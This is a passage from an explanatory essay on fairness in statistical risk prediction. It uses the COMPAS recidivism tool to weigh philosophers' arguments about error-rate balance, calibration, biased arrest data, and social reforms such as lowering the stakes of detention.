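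Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the FPR to the FNR, which seems to show how a rule weighs the two kinds of mistake. A legal system that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black defendants, would plainly discriminate. COMPAS seems to do something similar, since the ratio in ProPublica's counts is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

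She concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. In the running example, a single cut-off of 0.5 treats everyone with a given score alike, yet the ratio is 7.4 in H and 2.1 in L. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1.

So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to check the data more carefully and to ask whether a tool compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, for example, a parole board that counts the abuse against them adds to the original wrong, even if its prediction is accurate. Her preferred remedy in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* is better prediction, which may mean letting a tool take race into account in selecting which other traits to use. Housing problems, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

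This position is compatible with Hedden's. A bolder defence makes error-rate balance a requirement. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) connects it to John Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity, which says that people's prospects should depend on their own efforts and not on their social group. The paper proves that this principle amounts to error-rate balance if everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. If everyone is equally deserving whatever their outcome, the principle requires equal selection rates.

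The assumption about desert is more plausible for borrowers who would all repay than for people whose coins land heads, since nobody earns the result of a coin flip. That weakens Hedden's example as an objection to this defence. Long's objection is that the decision-maker doesn't know the true outcomes. Suppose we know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, and that 30 of them must stay behind. Fairness then requires a lottery that gives men and women the same one-in-five chance of missing out. If we can only estimate heights, equalising those chances usually means treating a man and a woman differently even when their estimated heights are the same.

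The disagreement is about what a person's claim to fair treatment depends on. If it depends on the truth about them, a defendant who won't reoffend has a complaint when others who won't reoffend go free more often. If it depends on the available evidence, she can only ask for the same treatment as others with the same evidence against them.

### Does fairness require calibration?

A critic can also escape the dilemma by keeping error-rate balance and giving up calibration. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that fairness requires calibration only in some situations. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, using an account by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that either makes that group worse off or expresses hostility or contempt.

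In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film service that scores each film by how likely they are to enjoy it. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so each of them watches whenever the score is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches some films he will probably dislike and skips some he would probably enjoy, and men as a group end up worse off. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this. If men's bad choices are films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, and women's are films they have a 40% chance of enjoying, men lose an average of 0.8 per bad choice and women lose 0.2.

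In the second case, a judge uses different cut-offs for men and women to equalise both error rates. The resulting labels violate sufficiency, but the defendants don't rely on the labels to make their own choices. The harm comes from needless detention, and men and women who wouldn't reoffend are equally likely to be detained. Loi and Heitz conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge therefore doesn't discriminate.

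That conclusion depends on averaging the harm over people who wouldn't reoffend. If H and L both have an FPR of 0.22, the judge needlessly detains 10% of everyone in H and 14% of everyone in L, because a larger share of L wouldn't reoffend. Loi and Heitz consider averaging the harm over everyone in each group instead, and show that equalising this average doesn't require sufficiency either.

A harder case is a woman whom the judge detains at a level of risk at which a man would go free. On Long's view, she has an obvious complaint unless detention is worse for men, but she has none if fairness depends only on whether women as a group are worse off. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that their result holds only for their definition of fairness, and that breaking calibration may be wrong for other reasons.

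In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues against the calibration requirement by observing that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias when employers hire without algorithms. It is hard to see, he argues, why algorithms should be different. A defender of calibration could answer that we judge such hiring too leniently, since an employer rarely has the data to check whether its judgements are calibrated.

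Even if fairness requires calibration, it requires more than that, because a lender can discard information about one group and still have calibrated scores. If the lender gives everyone in L a score of 0.38, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all of them, including the fifth who have a 90% chance of repaying. Long agrees that calibration isn't enough, and distinguishes sharing out the risk of mistakes properly from keeping that risk as low as possible, which this lender fails to do.

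Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual reason for wanting calibration, which is that the same score then means the same thing for everybody. Each person belongs to many groups, and the risk can differ between them. Suppose half the people in H with a score of 0.5 have steady jobs and a 20% risk of reoffending, while the other half have no steady job and an 80% risk. The score is calibrated in H, but it is too high for the first half and too low for the second. Knowing that the score is calibrated by race doesn't tell a judge which group's rate to apply to a defendant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

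Checking calibration in more groups can't completely solve the problem. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong form a group in which it is miscalibrated. Nobody can identify that group in advance, so calibration in every group is an unreasonable standard for a real tool. But the example of the two halves needs only a feature that a court could easily record.

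A modest case for calibration remains, since a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race still has no reason to read a calibrated score differently for Black and white defendants. Hu refutes the further inference that the score is therefore right, or fair, for a particular defendant. She argues that the same kind of inference fails for every statistical criterion that compares groups, so her objection doesn't favour equal error rates over calibration.

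### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The COMPAS base rates measure new arrests, not new crimes. The arguments so far have mostly treated the two as the same, but the difference could change what the theorems imply.

Suppose that Black and white defendants in Broward County actually reoffended at the same rate, 51%. Suppose also that the police caught every Black reoffender but only 77% of the white ones, regardless of their scores, and arrested nobody who was innocent. ProPublica's counts would be the same, but the rates based on actual offences would differ from those based on arrests.

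| | Black defendants | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, by offences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 77% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% | 38% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 48% |

A "higher risk" label is slightly more reliable for Black defendants when judged by arrests, but 14 percentage points less reliable for them when judged by offences. The theorems would still hold for arrests, but the base rates for offences are equal, so a court would be wrong to accept any of the gaps measured by offences as mathematically inevitable. The usual calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem, because it relies on the same arrest records.

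Nobody claims the real situation is this extreme. Long thinks biased policing plausibly makes COMPAS miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending, and says this should be corrected. But correcting the miscalibration is a different task from equalising false positive rates, and the two could require opposite changes, because arrest records can also overstate crime in a group with a low base rate.

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that biased enforcement explains only part of the gap in the United States. He says that past and present discrimination, not inherent criminality, has created conditions that put Black people at higher risk of committing crimes. An analyst can't tell from arrest counts alone how much of a gap comes from policing and how much from behaviour, and so needs an independent measure of offending. Hellman discusses the partial remedy of using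 only arrests for serious violent crime, where the records are probably more reliable.

### Changing what surrounds the decision

If part of the base-rate gap is real and results from injustice, correcting the data won't remove the conflict. Green argues that the conflict looks unavoidable only because researchers study a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed.

His best argument is that even a perfect risk tool, which satisfies both calibration and error-rate balance, can be unjust. For groups like H and L, using it would send 54% of H and 38% of L to jail. If discrimination caused H's higher rate, this would punish H for having suffered discrimination. Meeting all the usual criteria is therefore not enough for justice, and a theorem about when they conflict can't be the main obstacle to it.

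Green proposes two kinds of reform. The first narrows the base-rate gap, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, each of which has reduced crime in studies he cites. If H's base rate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 and the groups still shared a PPV of 0.78 and a FOR of 0.22, then by the formulas for a shared pair the FPR gap would fall from 0.17 to 0.07 and the FNR gap from 0.24 to 0.14.

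The second reform makes a false positive much less harmful. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have observed no increase in reoffending. Courts can also respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail.

Lowering the stakes can change which mistakes matter, though. If a high-risk label brings help, the harmful mistake is missing someone who needs it. Under sufficiency, this happens more often in the group with the lower base rate. Lowering the stakes is still an improvement if missing out on help is less harmful than needless detention.

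A more serious difficulty is that social reforms take years, and a judge with a defendant in court today still has to apply some standard. Green's framework offers little guidance on which one. He does accept the usual statistical tests when a disparity doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision won't deepen one. In high-stakes cases, he worries that a "fair" tool makes preventive detention look legitimate and so delays its replacement.

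Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion but argues that the predictor itself can be fair. He compares the predictor to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which hurts poor commuters most. The best policy may be to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners, instead of using the charge to address both traffic and inequality. Likewise, a government can leave a predictor unchanged and address unjust results through reparations, criminal justice reform or different cut-offs.

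These other remedies may be politically impossible, and the company that builds a predictor usually has no power over them. Hedden accepts that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or stop using even a fair predictor.
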